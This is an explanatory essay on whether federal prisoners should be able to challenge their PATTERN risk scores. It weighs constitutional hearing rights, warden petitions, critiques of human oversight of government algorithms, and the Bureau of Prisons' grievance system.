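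Stimson, a legal fellow at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, calls the assessments officers made before statistical tools "idiosyncratic, opaque, and largely unreviewable". He was defending standard tools in general and did not discuss appeals. His description fits an officer's private hunch better than it fits a board that must publish criteria and give written reasons. But two panels could still read the same criteria differently, and Krent and Rucker warn that too many exceptions would bring back the subjectivity the algorithm was partly designed to avoid.

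One item from PATTERN's history shows how this could happen. The first draft gave people credit for surrendering voluntarily to begin their sentences. Cyphert quotes an objection from the Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy organization, that such surrenders occur most often in special circumstances or when the defendant is affluent. In January 2020 the Justice Department removed the item, along with age at first arrest or conviction, because both might be associated with bias. It accepted a loss of about 1% in predictive accuracy. If a reviewer could consider any relevant fact that the tool lacks, a prisoner with a good lawyer could cite his voluntary surrender to regain the advantage, while prisoners unable to argue for it would still go without.

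However, treating two men with the same score alike ignores a difference that matters if one has had a disabling stroke and the other is healthy. The fairness argument therefore supports a short list of grounds for exceptions, which officials apply in the same way to everyone, rather than a ban on all exceptions.

### A constitutional right to a brief hearing

Krent, a law professor at Chicago-Kent College of Law, and Rucker, then a student there, conclude that the Constitution requires the Bureau to hold hearings for some prisoners who dispute their exclusion, but that these can be brief and informal.

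They begin with Congress's decision to make early release depend on a finding about risk and to write that eligible prisoners "shall earn" credits. If Congress had offered no early release, or left it entirely to the discretion of officials, prisoners would have had no right to a hearing. The Supreme Court has treated similar commitments as creating a liberty interest, meaning an interest in freedom that the government cannot take away without fair procedure. In *Wolff v. McDonnell* (1974), for example, it found a liberty interest in good-time credits that Nebraska law allowed officials to revoke only for misconduct.

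The Court later narrowed this doctrine in *Sandin v. Conner* (1995). It limited such claims to restrictions that impose an "atypical and significant hardship" compared with ordinary prison life, and rejected a claim over thirty days in segregation. Krent and Rucker think time credits meet this test because the credits determine when someone leaves prison.

Courts have been unreceptive to this step. Krent and Rucker acknowledged that none had yet recognized a liberty interest in the Act's earned credits, and that a New Jersey federal court had recently declined to. In *Alexander v. Greene* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania held that a prisoner had no vested liberty interest in a halfway-house placement. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland rejected Ivoree Tinsley's petition challenging the Bureau's practice of not applying his credits because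 of his PATTERN score. Krent and Rucker can answer the Pennsylvania ruling more easily, because it concerned the Second Chance Act, an older law under which the Bureau "may" place someone in a halfway house, while they rely on the word "shall" in the First Step Act.

If there is a liberty interest, the next question is whether a score alone can settle the matter. Krent and Rucker compare the score to a presumption that nobody may rebut. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. LaFleur* (1974), a school board required pregnant teachers to stop work several months before they were due, on the theory that they were no longer fit to teach. The Supreme Court held that the board could not presume this of every pregnant teacher and had to consider medical evidence about each one. Similarly, officials presume that a prisoner whom PATTERN excludes is too risky and give him no chance to show otherwise.

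*LaFleur* is weak support by itself. A year later, in *Weinberger v. Salfi* (1975), the Court upheld a rule about welfare benefits, reasoning that Congress could rationally prefer an imprecise rule to the expense of deciding every case individually. Krent and Rucker reply that the Court never abandoned *LaFleur* where significant liberty is at stake.

*Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) is closer to PATTERN. To decide whether people claiming disability benefits could still find work, federal officials looked up their age, education and medical limitations in a grid based on general findings about the job market. The Court upheld the grid but noted that claimants could show at a hearing that it did not apply to them. Krent and Rucker conclude that an agency may decide by formula if it leaves some room for individual evidence. This goes a little beyond the case. The regulations already provided a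 hearing, so the Court did not have to decide whether the Constitution would have required one.

The last step is to determine how elaborate the hearing must be. *Wilkinson v. Austin* (2005) involved Ohio's highest-security prison, where officials placed people based partly on a numerical security classification. Conditions were so harsh that the Court readily found a liberty interest. Yet it required only that officials give the prisoner a brief summary of the facts behind the placement and a chance to rebut them. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), it had similarly held that a school could suspend a student after an informal conversation in which he gave his side of the story.

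Under the general test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court weighs the person's interest, the risk of error and the likely value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. Krent and Rucker take the test to allow an informal process when errors are unlikely and the burden would be heavy. Hamilton describes faults in the tool itself that put about 14,000 people in the wrong category. Supporters of a board could cite these faults to question whether errors are unlikely, but a hearing for one prisoner would not have caught them. Nobody seems to have measured the relevant figure, which is how often individual records contain errors that change a category.

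Krent and Rucker would give the prisoner notice, a chance to consult a lawyer or other outside adviser, and an opportunity to present information, but would not require witnesses. The Bureau could create a standard form for disputing the facts behind a score, and the warden would review the completed form. Or it could use its existing grievance system, the Administrative Remedy Program, and add a brief appearance before the warden.

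They would also require the Bureau to give excluded prisoners who ask the facts it used to compute their scores, except for confidential information. They cite *State v. Walls* (2017), in which a Kansas appeals court found that a trial judge should have disclosed the data behind a risk assessment before using it to impose strict probation. The defendant could challenge the data but not the design of the assessment.

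The right to dispute a fact would be of little use without disclosure. A prisoner who filed a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Illinois in June 2021 said that the Federal Bureau of Prisons had denied him a copy of his score. Under the Bureau's policy on time credits, *First Step Act of 2018* (2023), prisoners now receive an updated plan with their risk level after each reassessment. But a prisoner who learns only that he is medium risk still can't tell which item, if any, is wrong.

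### The people whom the argument leaves out

Krent and Rucker propose a much narrower right to a hearing than their general principle might suggest. It covers only prisoners whom PATTERN excludes from early release because factors they cannot change keep their scores too high, however well they behave and whatever courses they take. At the hearing, these prisoners could correct the facts behind the score or present facts that the tool leaves out, but they could not argue that it gives too much weight to a fact it includes. Krent and Rucker reason that any general rule will be unfair to someone, and that re-weighing the factors for each person would defeat the purpose of having a rule. Someone who thinks the weights are wrong for everyone would have to challenge the tool as a whole, for instance under the law that governs federal regulations.

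They estimate that about 1,500 people would qualify, or 1% of the roughly 150,000 people the federal system held. The Justice Department had estimated that the other 99% could become eligible for early release. A critic from the advocacy group FreedomWorks had argued that some prisoners would stay ineligible whatever they did. No risk category covers this group, so the Bureau would have to identify its members by working out how far each person's score could fall.

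The misdated incident report puts the 34-year-old at medium risk, but he could return to low risk by finishing a course or getting older. Because PATTERN has not excluded him, Krent and Rucker would give him no constitutional right to a hearing, though they say he might be able to file a grievance.

They reason that his early release was uncertain anyway. When they wrote, the Bureau had not guaranteed anyone a place in the programs that earn credits, and at best a prisoner could join a waiting list. They cite a footnote in *Moody v. Daggett* (1976), where the Supreme Court said that the classification of federal prisoners and their eligibility for rehabilitative programs do not automatically trigger due process. They concede that their line between exclusion and a bad category "may seem artificial".

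For many prisoners, being able in theory to reach a lower risk category makes little difference. The roughly 25,000 people who could earn credits but not normally use them outnumber those in Krent and Rucker's estimate by more than sixteen to one. In a 2023 case before a U.S. District Court, a declaration for the warden stated that a prisoner named LaPuente had stayed at medium risk throughout his imprisonment and so could not apply his credits. Although he could in theory have reached a lower category, the effect on his credits was the same as if PATTERN had excluded him from the start.

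Later changes have also weakened the reason for drawing the line there. Under the time-credit policy the Federal Bureau of Prisons adopted in November 2022, after the article appeared, a prisoner on a waiting list for a recommended program keeps earning credits, normally for up to two assessment periods. Credits therefore depend less on getting a place, and the main obstacle for a medium-risk prisoner is the risk category itself. Krent and Rucker had allowed in a footnote that similar protections might have to extend to all prisoners if the Bureau came to run its programs more formulaically. Their reasoning may now apply to the prisoners they left out, although the shortage of halfway-house places still makes the benefit uncertain.

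If it does, they could no longer cite a caseload of 1,500 to show that hearings would not be too great a burden. A paper form might still be manageable for a larger group, because many disputes could be settled by comparing two documents. Hearings about omitted facts would take longer, so the case for strictly limiting them is stronger.

Delay matters too, because credits can lose their value. In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), lawyers for Terrell Hargrove asked the Supreme Court to resolve a disagreement between two appeals courts about credits left over when someone finishes a prison term. The Ninth Circuit held that these credits can shorten the period of supervised release that follows, but the Sixth Circuit held that they can't. By the petition's account, leftover credits are therefore worthless in the Sixth Circuit, so a prisoner there who proves an error on the day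 his prison term ends gains nothing from the correction.

### The petition to the warden

People classified as medium or high risk can already petition the warden for an exception. In *Charles Gatson v. Warden Carter* (2025), the Maryland federal court described the petition as a way to ask for credits to count toward either prerelease custody or supervised release. A defender of existing channels can argue that Congress provided it for the rare cases in which a fact the score doesn't capture should override the score.

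The warden must make three findings. A man who can no longer walk could offer medical evidence for two of them, that he would not be a danger to society and that he is unlikely to reoffend. The third, that he has made a good-faith effort, can help people whose achievements PATTERN ignores, since completing most of the Bureau's approved programs and activities doesn't lower a score. But a prisoner who never took a course and has just become seriously ill might fail on effort, even though his illness has made him harmless.

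Prisoners at medium risk on the general scale will have trouble showing that they are unlikely to reoffend. More than half of the men in that category had a new arrest or returned to custody, so the warden has to reject what the score implies to find a typical one "unlikely" to reoffend. Men who score above low risk only on the violent scale will find it easier to show this, because their general score suggests that a new arrest is less likely than not.

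The petition also leaves the score unchanged, which matters to prisoners who dispute how staff scored them. A prisoner, Conley, told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio that the Bureau had raised his risk level by misinterpreting "crime of violence." Staff had reviewed the scoring, found it appropriate, and told him he could seek relief from his warden.

There seems to be no published count of petitions filed or granted. The Bureau seldom grants them, but even an exact approval rate would be hard to interpret. A low rate could mean that few cases justify an exception, or that wardens refuse good petitions for bad reasons. One would have to read the refusals to tell which is happening.

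Cyphert suspects that exceptions are rare for bad reasons. She worries about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, and cites research suggesting that judges defer to computer-generated results. Defenders can reply that staying close to the score is usually right, if formulas predict as well as Meehl found. This reply fails when the score is miscalculated, because the warden is then anchored to a mistake. Board members would see the same number, so a board would not remove the anchor. Staff could reduce the danger without a board by checking the facts and points before a petition reaches the warden.

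Believers in rare exceptions can largely accept her point about wardens' own biases. It applies to anyone with the power to make exceptions, including board members, and is a reason to keep that power narrow. A panel may dilute one person's prejudice, but it won't help if the members share it.

Cyphert's remaining objection, that wardens fear bad publicity, is the hardest for defenders to answer. This fear only pushes wardens toward refusal, because probably nobody outside a harmless man's family will notice if he stays in prison another year. Wardens therefore have a reason to refuse even when the evidence is strong, especially if the original crime was notorious. A disabled man whose offense made headlines could lose his petition even though his case includes the sort of decisive, verifiable fact that Meehl thought should override a formula. Defenders could propose that wardens give written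 reasons on each of the three findings and that a regional office review refusals. That would keep the decision within existing channels, but defenders would be conceding that the warden should not have the last word.

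## The case against relying on case-by-case review

Supporters of a review board and defenders of the warden's petition disagree about who should review a disputed score, but both rely on a person to review it. Other critics think such reviews should not be the main safeguard. If people are poor judges of a computer's individual predictions, a right to human review may do little for the person who asks for it, and it may make a bad tool easier to keep using.

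Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, has made this argument most fully. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policy documents that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. He concluded that most people can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies give governments an excuse to use tools they should have fixed or rejected.

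### What the policies ask of a reviewer

Of the 41 documents, 23 are laws or bills and eight are official guidance. The other ten are manuals, court rulings and similar papers about American risk tools in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions that a computer makes alone. Fourteen allow the algorithm but require that a person be free to depart from it. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement, which usually means the reviewer can overrule the algorithm, understands how it works and considers other information too.

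Green collected the documents by searching recent legislation, academic work and news stories, so his counts don't show how common each approach is worldwide. He found that the policies rarely cited evidence that human oversight works. Those that mentioned research mostly used it to warn that people rely too much on computers.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Where an exception applies, the person can usually ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The article doesn't specify what the reviewer must check. European regulators state in their guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that the review must be more than a token gesture.

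A separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive, puts similar limits on criminal justice agencies. If a European prison used PATTERN, the risk category would probably count as solely automated, because software produces it from the record without anyone exercising judgment. On Green's reading of such laws, the prison could escape the restriction by having an official approve each category. The regulators' guidance is meant to prevent this, but he points out that it gives no standard for telling a real review from a mere signature.

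Article 14 of the EU's AI Act asks for more. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* summary, high-risk AI systems must be designed so that people can oversee them in use, with safeguards in proportion to the risk. The wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya lists what the overseer must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
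- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output.

The overseer must also be able to stop the system safely. Nothing on this list requires anyone to measure how often overseers catch a mistake. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a journal article, adds that the law concentrates on AI providers and so deals poorly with automation bias caused by a system's design or the setting in which people use it. A prison officer given two hundred scores to approve in a day would probably rely on them, however clearly the supplier's manual warned against it.

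Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply yet. It was due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The list includes tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending, so the December 2027 date would normally apply to a prison risk score.

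### Why people may be unable to do it

Green first claims that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies describe. He distinguishes two kinds of mistake caused by automation bias. The first is failing to act because the computer raised no alarm. For example, a warden may never check the date of an incident report because the software flagged nothing. The second is following the computer's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. A warden may read that a disciplinary officer threw the report out and still refuse a petition because the score is medium.

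In the research he cites, however, people often overrule algorithms, usually in the wrong cases. He also doubts the usual remedies, because training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and explaining a recommendation can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

He thinks part of the problem is the task itself. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to pick out its bad predictions, which is harder than making a prediction from scratch. The policies are also meant to provide both the consistency of a rule and the flexibility of individual judgment, and these goals conflict. Officials who almost never override the score appear to be approving it automatically, but frequent overrides sacrifice the consistency that justified the tool. An agency can't tell whether its reviewers are doing well until it decides how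 much of each it wants.

A prison review board would give people a right to ask for review after a decision, which leaves the work of challenging it to someone it has already harmed. Green expects many people to lack the knowledge or means to use such a right, and those who use it may wait a long time for a remedy. Both problems are likely to be worse in prison, where many people read poorly and cannot easily get documents or advice.

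However, most of this argument concerns people's ability to judge predictions, which a reviewer doesn't need to correct a record. For the misdated incident report, the reviewer has to compare the date in SENTRY with the date on the original report. Automation bias could keep the reviewer from looking, but requiring someone to pull the original would remove much of that danger. The argument is stronger against reviews of information the tool omits. To decide how much a stroke or a new marriage reduces a man's risk, a reviewer has to make a prediction and weigh it against the tool's.

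The evidence is also less uniform than the claim suggests. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He considers how good human oversight can get an open research question.

### How review can protect a faulty tool

Green's second claim is that requiring human oversight makes governments and the public too comfortable with faulty algorithms. The main legal example is the *Loomis* ruling on COMPAS scores in sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court responded to concerns about the tool's accuracy and fairness by requiring a written list of those concerns to accompany each score and by telling judges to use their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

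Green finds this reasoning circular. If a score may only support a sentence the judge would have chosen anyway, there is no reason to compute it. If it is meant to improve sentencing, it has to change some sentences, and the court was unwilling to accept that. He thinks a court that distrusted the scores should have kept them from judges until they improved.

Human oversight can also shift blame from the people who chose a tool to the people who use it. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the way officers had conducted the investigation, and the police chief did the same on national television. Two officers faced discipline. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the suppliers had far more say than the officers over whether it would be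 used.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the person operating it takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they believed the reactor had too much water, when it was losing water. Early headlines blamed human error, but the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known about a troublesome pipe for weeks and chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it.

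The pattern recurred in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Days after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges. Investigators later found that the car's software had failed to recognize the pedestrian and that its automatic braking was switched off. The driver may well have been inattentive, but Elish objects that it was a poor plan to expect someone to sit idle for long periods and then take over within seconds.

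She does not think this happens in every failure. In the 1980s, software errors in a radiation machine called the Therac-25 caused massive overdoses in several patients, and the manufacturer took the blame. The technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and investigators had spent months tracing the fault and had found it by the time the accidents became public. Operators are more likely to be blamed unfairly after a sudden, well-publicized event in which they seemed to be in control.

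Elish wrote about accidents and public perceptions of blame, and did not discuss prisons or legal liability. If her account also applies to review boards, it suggests that reviewers would be blamed mainly for letting people out. When someone released early commits a serious crime, the event is sudden, the press covers it, and a reviewer has signed the approval. Board members could therefore face the same pressure to refuse release that Cyphert described in wardens, even if they don't answer to a warden.

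PATTERN's history only partly fits the theory. People discovered the faults in version 1.2 gradually, as they did with the Therac-25, and critics and reporters mostly blamed the tool rather than the case managers who used it. Officials also didn't need a review board to make PATTERN acceptable. Congress required a risk assessment system, and the Bureau has used PATTERN since 2020 without a review board. Green supports the legitimizing effect with examples, which can't show how many tools governments would have rejected if they could not have promised human oversight.

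A board might still make PATTERN harder to replace. The Justice Department could point to the board whenever critics asked for better data or a different outcome measure. The department could also treat an uncorrected error as the fault of a prisoner who didn't appeal or of a board that missed it. Even perfect reviewers would not remove this concern. Green thinks some uses of algorithms are unjust however accurate they are, and effective quality control makes those uses harder to oppose.

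### Proof before use

Green wants agencies to publish a written justification and then obtain approval from the public or an elected body before they use an algorithm in an important decision. He does not want governments to ban all algorithms or to let them run without human oversight.

The justification would start with any uses that are unacceptable at any level of accuracy. If the proposed use isn't one of them, the agency would ask how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm, in his sense, has passed rigorous tests for the task, predicts an outcome that can be measured properly, and has code and training data that outsiders can inspect. The standard rises with the stakes. He combines the two considerations like this:

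| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, wholly or mainly | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

It isn't clear where PATTERN belongs. Deciding whether a prisoner is low risk is close to pure prediction, which Green is most willing to leave to an algorithm. Ruling on the warden's petition takes more discretion, since it involves judging whether the prisoner has made a good-faith effort. PATTERN's published scoring guide and yearly tests are reasons to trust it, but the department's refusal to release all the underlying data and the use of arrests to measure reoffending are reasons not to.

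If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency would also have to show that they can. Green suggests experimenting with ordinary volunteers first, because that is quick and cheap, and then running laboratory tests with the officials who would use the tool. The agency would adopt the arrangement only if it improved decisions in these tests, and would then keep monitoring it, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

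The same rule could apply to a review board. Before the board opened, the Bureau could give prospective members a set of old files, some with planted errors, such as a wrong date or cut-points from the wrong version, and others with none. It would count how many errors the members found and how many correct scores they wrongly changed. It could also test whether members did better when they read the documents before seeing the score, since Green reports that people can benefit from first making their own judgment. There seems to be no published test of this kind for wardens who decide petitions.

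Green's local model for the approval stage is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology. He proposes that federal agencies follow the procedure that already governs new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how it responded. This is a weaker check than the council's vote because the agency still makes the final decision, though a court may later review whether it took the comments seriously. The Justice Department took comments on the first draft of PATTERN. Because Congress has ordered the Bureau to use a risk assessment system, public disapproval of PATTERN could lead to a different tool but could not end risk assessment without a new law.

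### Fixing the tool for everyone

Many critics conclude that effort should go into testing and repairing the tool as a whole. The American Civil Liberties Union's comments on PATTERN mostly take this view. In *Formal Statement of the American Civil Liberties Union*, Gerchick and Buskey (2022) wanted the general scale to predict new convictions instead of arrests and returns to custody. The department had said that it lacked the data. Gerchick and Buskey replied that it should at least know why people return to federal custody, and could stop counting returns for minor offenses or technical violations of supervision.

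They also objected to the weight PATTERN gives to facts a prisoner can't change. A man under 26 cannot reach minimum risk even with the best possible answer on every other item, including completed programs. His lowest possible general score is 13, and the minimum category ends at 5. He can still reach low risk, which gives him the same access to time credits, so the example is less damaging than it sounds. But it shows the limits of an appeal. His age and the points for it are correct, so a reviewer who checked his score would have nothing to change.

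Gerchick and Buskey also proposed a rule that would make some individual errors harmless. It would class people as minimum or low risk by their violent score, and use the general score only to exclude those it rates as high risk. The 34-year-old with the misdated incident report is at medium risk only on the general scale, so under this rule he could use his credits despite the error, without knowing about it or filing anything. They would combine this change with a switch to convictions. The change would also release some people whom the present rule holds back for good reason.

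Under the present rule, though, testing PATTERN as a whole would not help the 34-year-old. A revalidation assumes the Bureau's records are correct, so it would count him as an ordinary medium-risk man. Even when reviewers find a fault that affects everyone, fixing it takes time. The Bureau used version 1.2 for more than two years before replacing it, and some people would have finished their sentences in that time.

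The Bureau could audit its records as well as its formula. If auditors checked a sample of files and found many wrong dates, they could order a search of the rest, which would help prisoners who would never have complained. But unless the search reached his file, the 34-year-old would still need a way to report the error in it, and someone with the power to correct it.

Experience in England and Wales supports this reply. The Prison Reform Trust (2025), a charity that runs an advice service for prisoners, told a parliamentary committee that staff copy wrong information from one assessment report to the next, which makes the original mistake hard to trace and hard for prisoners to get removed. The charity wants the outputs of the prison service's algorithms to be published regularly at national level. It also wants an independent arbiter who could order inaccurate data removed, followed by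 a full review of the decision that relied on it.

Green's position allows for a review board if tests show that its reviewers can do the job. He would object to an agency that used the board to justify a tool it could not otherwise justify.

### Ending the use of scores

A more radical conclusion is that governments should stop using risk scores to decide who goes free. One argument is that even a more accurate score would keep a person in prison longer because of what similar people did. Two men may have behaved equally well in prison, yet one stays longer because people with his age and record were arrested more often. Where those arrests partly reflect heavier policing, police decisions about other people also lengthen his stay. The Prison Reform Trust, which does not oppose such tools in general, asks whether similarity to other people in a dataset is a fair basis for deciding how a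 prisoner progresses.

The American Civil Liberties Union has come close to this position on PATTERN. Gerchick and Buskey wrote that the tool's continuing problems underscore the "inherent difficulties" of using risk assessments to make decisions about liberty. But they ask for a better tool and wider access to credits, and do not ask the department to abolish risk scores. They also ask for the switch to convictions, which would repair the tool rather than end its use. In support of the switch, they cite a 2019 letter about PATTERN published by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups.

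Abolishing the PATTERN score would require Congress to change the First Step Act, and the effect would depend on what replaced the score. If Congress still allowed only lower-risk prisoners to use their credits, a warden or a board would have to judge risk without a formula. That would bring back the discretion that critics of federal parole objected to, and the studies that followed Meehl's work give little reason to expect more accurate predictions. Unaided judgment is also harder to check. Researchers could measure PATTERN's racial disparities because it applies the same published points to everyone, whereas a warden's private impressions leave no comparable record.

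Abolitionists can answer that human decisions can be guided without an algorithm. Green notes that agencies have other ways to limit officials' discretion, and that rejecting an algorithm doesn't require keeping the old system. Congress could also let everyone who earns credits use them, so that neither officials nor an algorithm would need to judge a prisoner's risk for this purpose.

The drawback would be earlier release for many people at medium or high risk, who are more likely to be arrested again. Most federal prisoners will get out eventually, but credits that move the date forward give some of them time to commit crimes that prison would have prevented. Congress could try to limit that risk by excluding more offenses from the credit system, though this would shut out many people whom PATTERN now rates as low risk.

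## Could a prison grievance system hear a challenge to a score?

Federal prisoners can already complain about almost any aspect of their confinement, including a risk score, through the Administrative Remedy Program, the Bureau of Prisons' internal grievance system. Hamilton called this route "insufficient and inapplicable" for scores. These are separate objections, because a system could be insufficient if it handles all complaints badly, but it is inapplicable only if something about scores prevents the officials who answer complaints from addressing them.

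### Four stages

A prisoner first tries to settle the problem informally with the staff member concerned. If that fails, he files a formal complaint with the warden. He can then appeal to a regional office and finally to the Bureau's central office in Washington. Federal regulations set deadlines for both sides. The table's bracketed figures are the officials' deadlines with the one extension the rules allow.

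| Stage | Form | Prisoner must file within | Officials must reply within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal attempt | Usually BP-8 | Part of the 20 days below | Varies by prison |
| Warden | BP-9 | 20 days of the event | 20 days (40) |
| Regional office | BP-10 | 20 days of the warden's reply | 30 days (60) |
| Central office | BP-11 | 30 days of the regional reply | 40 days (60) |

If officials miss a deadline, the prisoner may treat their silence as a refusal and appeal. A prisoner who fears reprisals can send a "sensitive" complaint straight to the regional office, which may reject it if staff there don't consider it sensitive.

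Officials can deny a grievance after considering it, or reject it without considering the substance because the paperwork broke a rule. A prisoner can often correct the form and resubmit a rejected grievance. *In federal prisons, the grievance system is designed to reject nearly all* (Nam-Sonenstein, 2026) tallies the reasons staff recorded for rejecting or closing medical grievances. About two in five concerned paperwork, such as a missing copy, illegible writing or the wrong size of paper. One in ten was that the prisoner had not first tried to settle the matter informally, and one in twelve was a missed deadline.

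These rules also control access to the courts. Under the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996, prisoners cannot sue over prison conditions until they have completed the whole grievance procedure, which is called exhaustion. The Supreme Court held in *Woodford v. Ngo* (2006) that they must also follow the procedure's deadlines and other rules, so one late appeal can bar a lawsuit. Before 1996, courts required exhaustion only if prison systems had shown that their procedures were fair. Margo Schlanger, a law professor at the University of Michigan, told reporters for *‘Rejected’*, The Marshall Project's 2026 investigation with NPR, that prison officials now have an interest in finding as many faults in grievances as they can.

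Prisoners who dispute their time credits usually petition for habeas corpus instead, asking a judge to decide whether the government is holding them lawfully. The 1996 Act generally doesn't cover these petitions. Judges have developed their own exhaustion rule for them, but they can waive it when a grievance would be pointless. A man who says that PATTERN gives too many points for youth could plausibly ask for a waiver, because nobody who answers grievances can change the points. The 34-year-old with the misdated incident report probably could not, because staff at his prison could correct the date.

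### How grievances fare

The newest figures come from the Bureau's database. In June 2024 the Bureau gave the Data Liberation Project, which publishes government data, records of nearly 1.8 million complaints and appeals filed between January 2000 and May 2024. The Marshall Project and NPR found that officials granted just under 7% of grievances in 2000 and less than 2% in 2023, the last full year covered. In 2023 officials rejected almost half for breaking procedural rules, denied a quarter on the merits, and closed another 29% for other reasons, often with a reply marked "for informational purposes only". The two news organizations asked the Bureau for later data in February 2025 but had not received it when they published.

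A low grant rate doesn't show how many of the failed complaints were justified. Some were surely trivial, and some prisoners got what they wanted without a formal grant. The Bureau told reporters it uses the "informational" label for cases that need no corrective action. If a case manager corrected a date before the warden replied, the database might list the complaint as closed rather than granted.

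The rejections are harder to explain away because nobody looked at the merits. But they account for only part of the low grant rate, since officials granted just roughly 7% of the 2023 grievances that they either granted or denied. The pattern is similar for the medical complaints Nam-Sonenstein examined for the decade from 2014. Officials granted 940 of 65,712 complaints, which was about 9% of those they decided on the merits.

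Other prison systems grant more, though they count in different ways. In 2023 California granted roughly 15% of grievances and appeals. Georgia granted, partly granted or resolved nearly 13%, and Texas resolved just over 4% in the prisoner's favor. The Bureau's own program also granted a much higher share at the start. Officials granted more than a third of complaints in a four-month trial of a version with two levels of review, held at three federal prisons before the Bureau adopted the system in 1974.

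None of these figures is specific to complaints about risk scores. They can show that the system is generally a poor place to bring a complaint, but a prisoner's chance of success may be higher than 2% if he has a certified document that contradicts his record, and lower if he only thinks his score is unfair.

### Lost appeals and fear of reprisal

Terri McGuire Mollica's case shows what exhaustion can mean in practice. A doctor at a federal prison in Alabama found a growth on Mollica's uterus in 2016. Mollica filed a grievance in December 2019 because she still had not received treatment. The warden took six months to answer, and the regional office took another six. She then sent her final appeal to the central office by certified mail and heard nothing. When she sued, a judge dismissed the case because the Bureau had no record of that appeal. Her lawyers used the tracking number to prove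 she had sent it. A federal appeals court revived the lawsuit in August 2025.

In another case, a man said he had handed his final appeal to the prison mail room in a stamped envelope. The Bureau said it never arrived. A court threw out his lawsuit in 2021, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal.

Prisoners, attorneys and advocates described similar problems in a survey for The Marshall Project's *Grievances in Federal Prison Rarely Succeed. Here’s How Prisoners Would Change That*. They said prisoners lost their papers when the Bureau transferred them mid-appeal, and got replies so late that they had little time left to appeal. Grievances are not confidential, and a prisoner may depend every day on the people he is accusing. These individual accounts can't show how often staff lose papers or retaliate, but the Bureau's replies confirm that the system has problems.

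A Bureau spokesperson acknowledged that the program needs an overhaul and told The Marshall Project that work on new guidance was under way. He said that the Bureau prohibits retaliation and investigates allegations of abuse, that prisoners go without a reply only in "rare instances", and that they can appeal as soon as an official deadline passes. Another spokesperson said that the program does not stop prisoners from suing. That is technically true, but a prisoner whose appeal goes missing may still lose the lawsuit.

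All these faults affect a challenge to a score just as they affect a complaint about medical care. Most of the remedies prisoners proposed would help with both: electronic filing, deadlines with consequences for staff, and reviewers who don't work for the prison. The Federal Prison Oversight Act of 2024 authorized an independent ombudsman to take complaints from prisoners and their families, but Congress has not funded the office.

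Disputing a score may sometimes carry less risk of retaliation than reporting abuse. The man with the misdated report accuses a clerk of a typing mistake, which is less serious than accusing a guard of assault. The informal stage can frighten people out of reporting abuse, but it could be the quickest way to get a date corrected.

### Which errors the officials could correct

To correct a score, an official needs the expertise to recognize the error, access to the relevant data and the authority to make the change. Nobody seems to have published a count of scores corrected through grievances, so the table lists what officials could do, inferred from who controls each part of PATTERN.

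| What is wrong | Prison staff and warden | Regional office | Central office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date or missing certificate | Can check and correct it | Can order a correction | Can order a correction |
| Unfounded incident report | Can overturn minor findings | Can overturn a hearing officer's finding | Can hear a further appeal |
| One person's facts miscoded | Can compare them with the scoring guide | Can order a new score | Can order a new score |
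| Bureau-wide counting rule | Cannot change it | Cannot change it | Can have it changed |
| Points or cut-points | Cannot change them | Cannot change them | Can only refer the problem |
| Relevant fact left out of the tool | Warden can grant a petition | Can review a refusal | Can review a refusal |

The existing system can already correct a wrong date, and doing so takes no statistical training. The case manager opens the prisoner's file, compares the original incident report with the entry in SENTRY and corrects the entry. Then someone runs the scoring software again.

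The grievance system can do even more for someone who denies the infraction, because prisoners appeal disciplinary decisions through the same program. In serious cases a hearing officer decides, and the appeal goes directly to the regional office. If officials there throw out the report, they also remove the basis for the points. A review board that only checked records would have to accept the report until someone else overturned it. Hamilton's word "inapplicable" is therefore too broad if it covers a miscounted or mistaken infraction.

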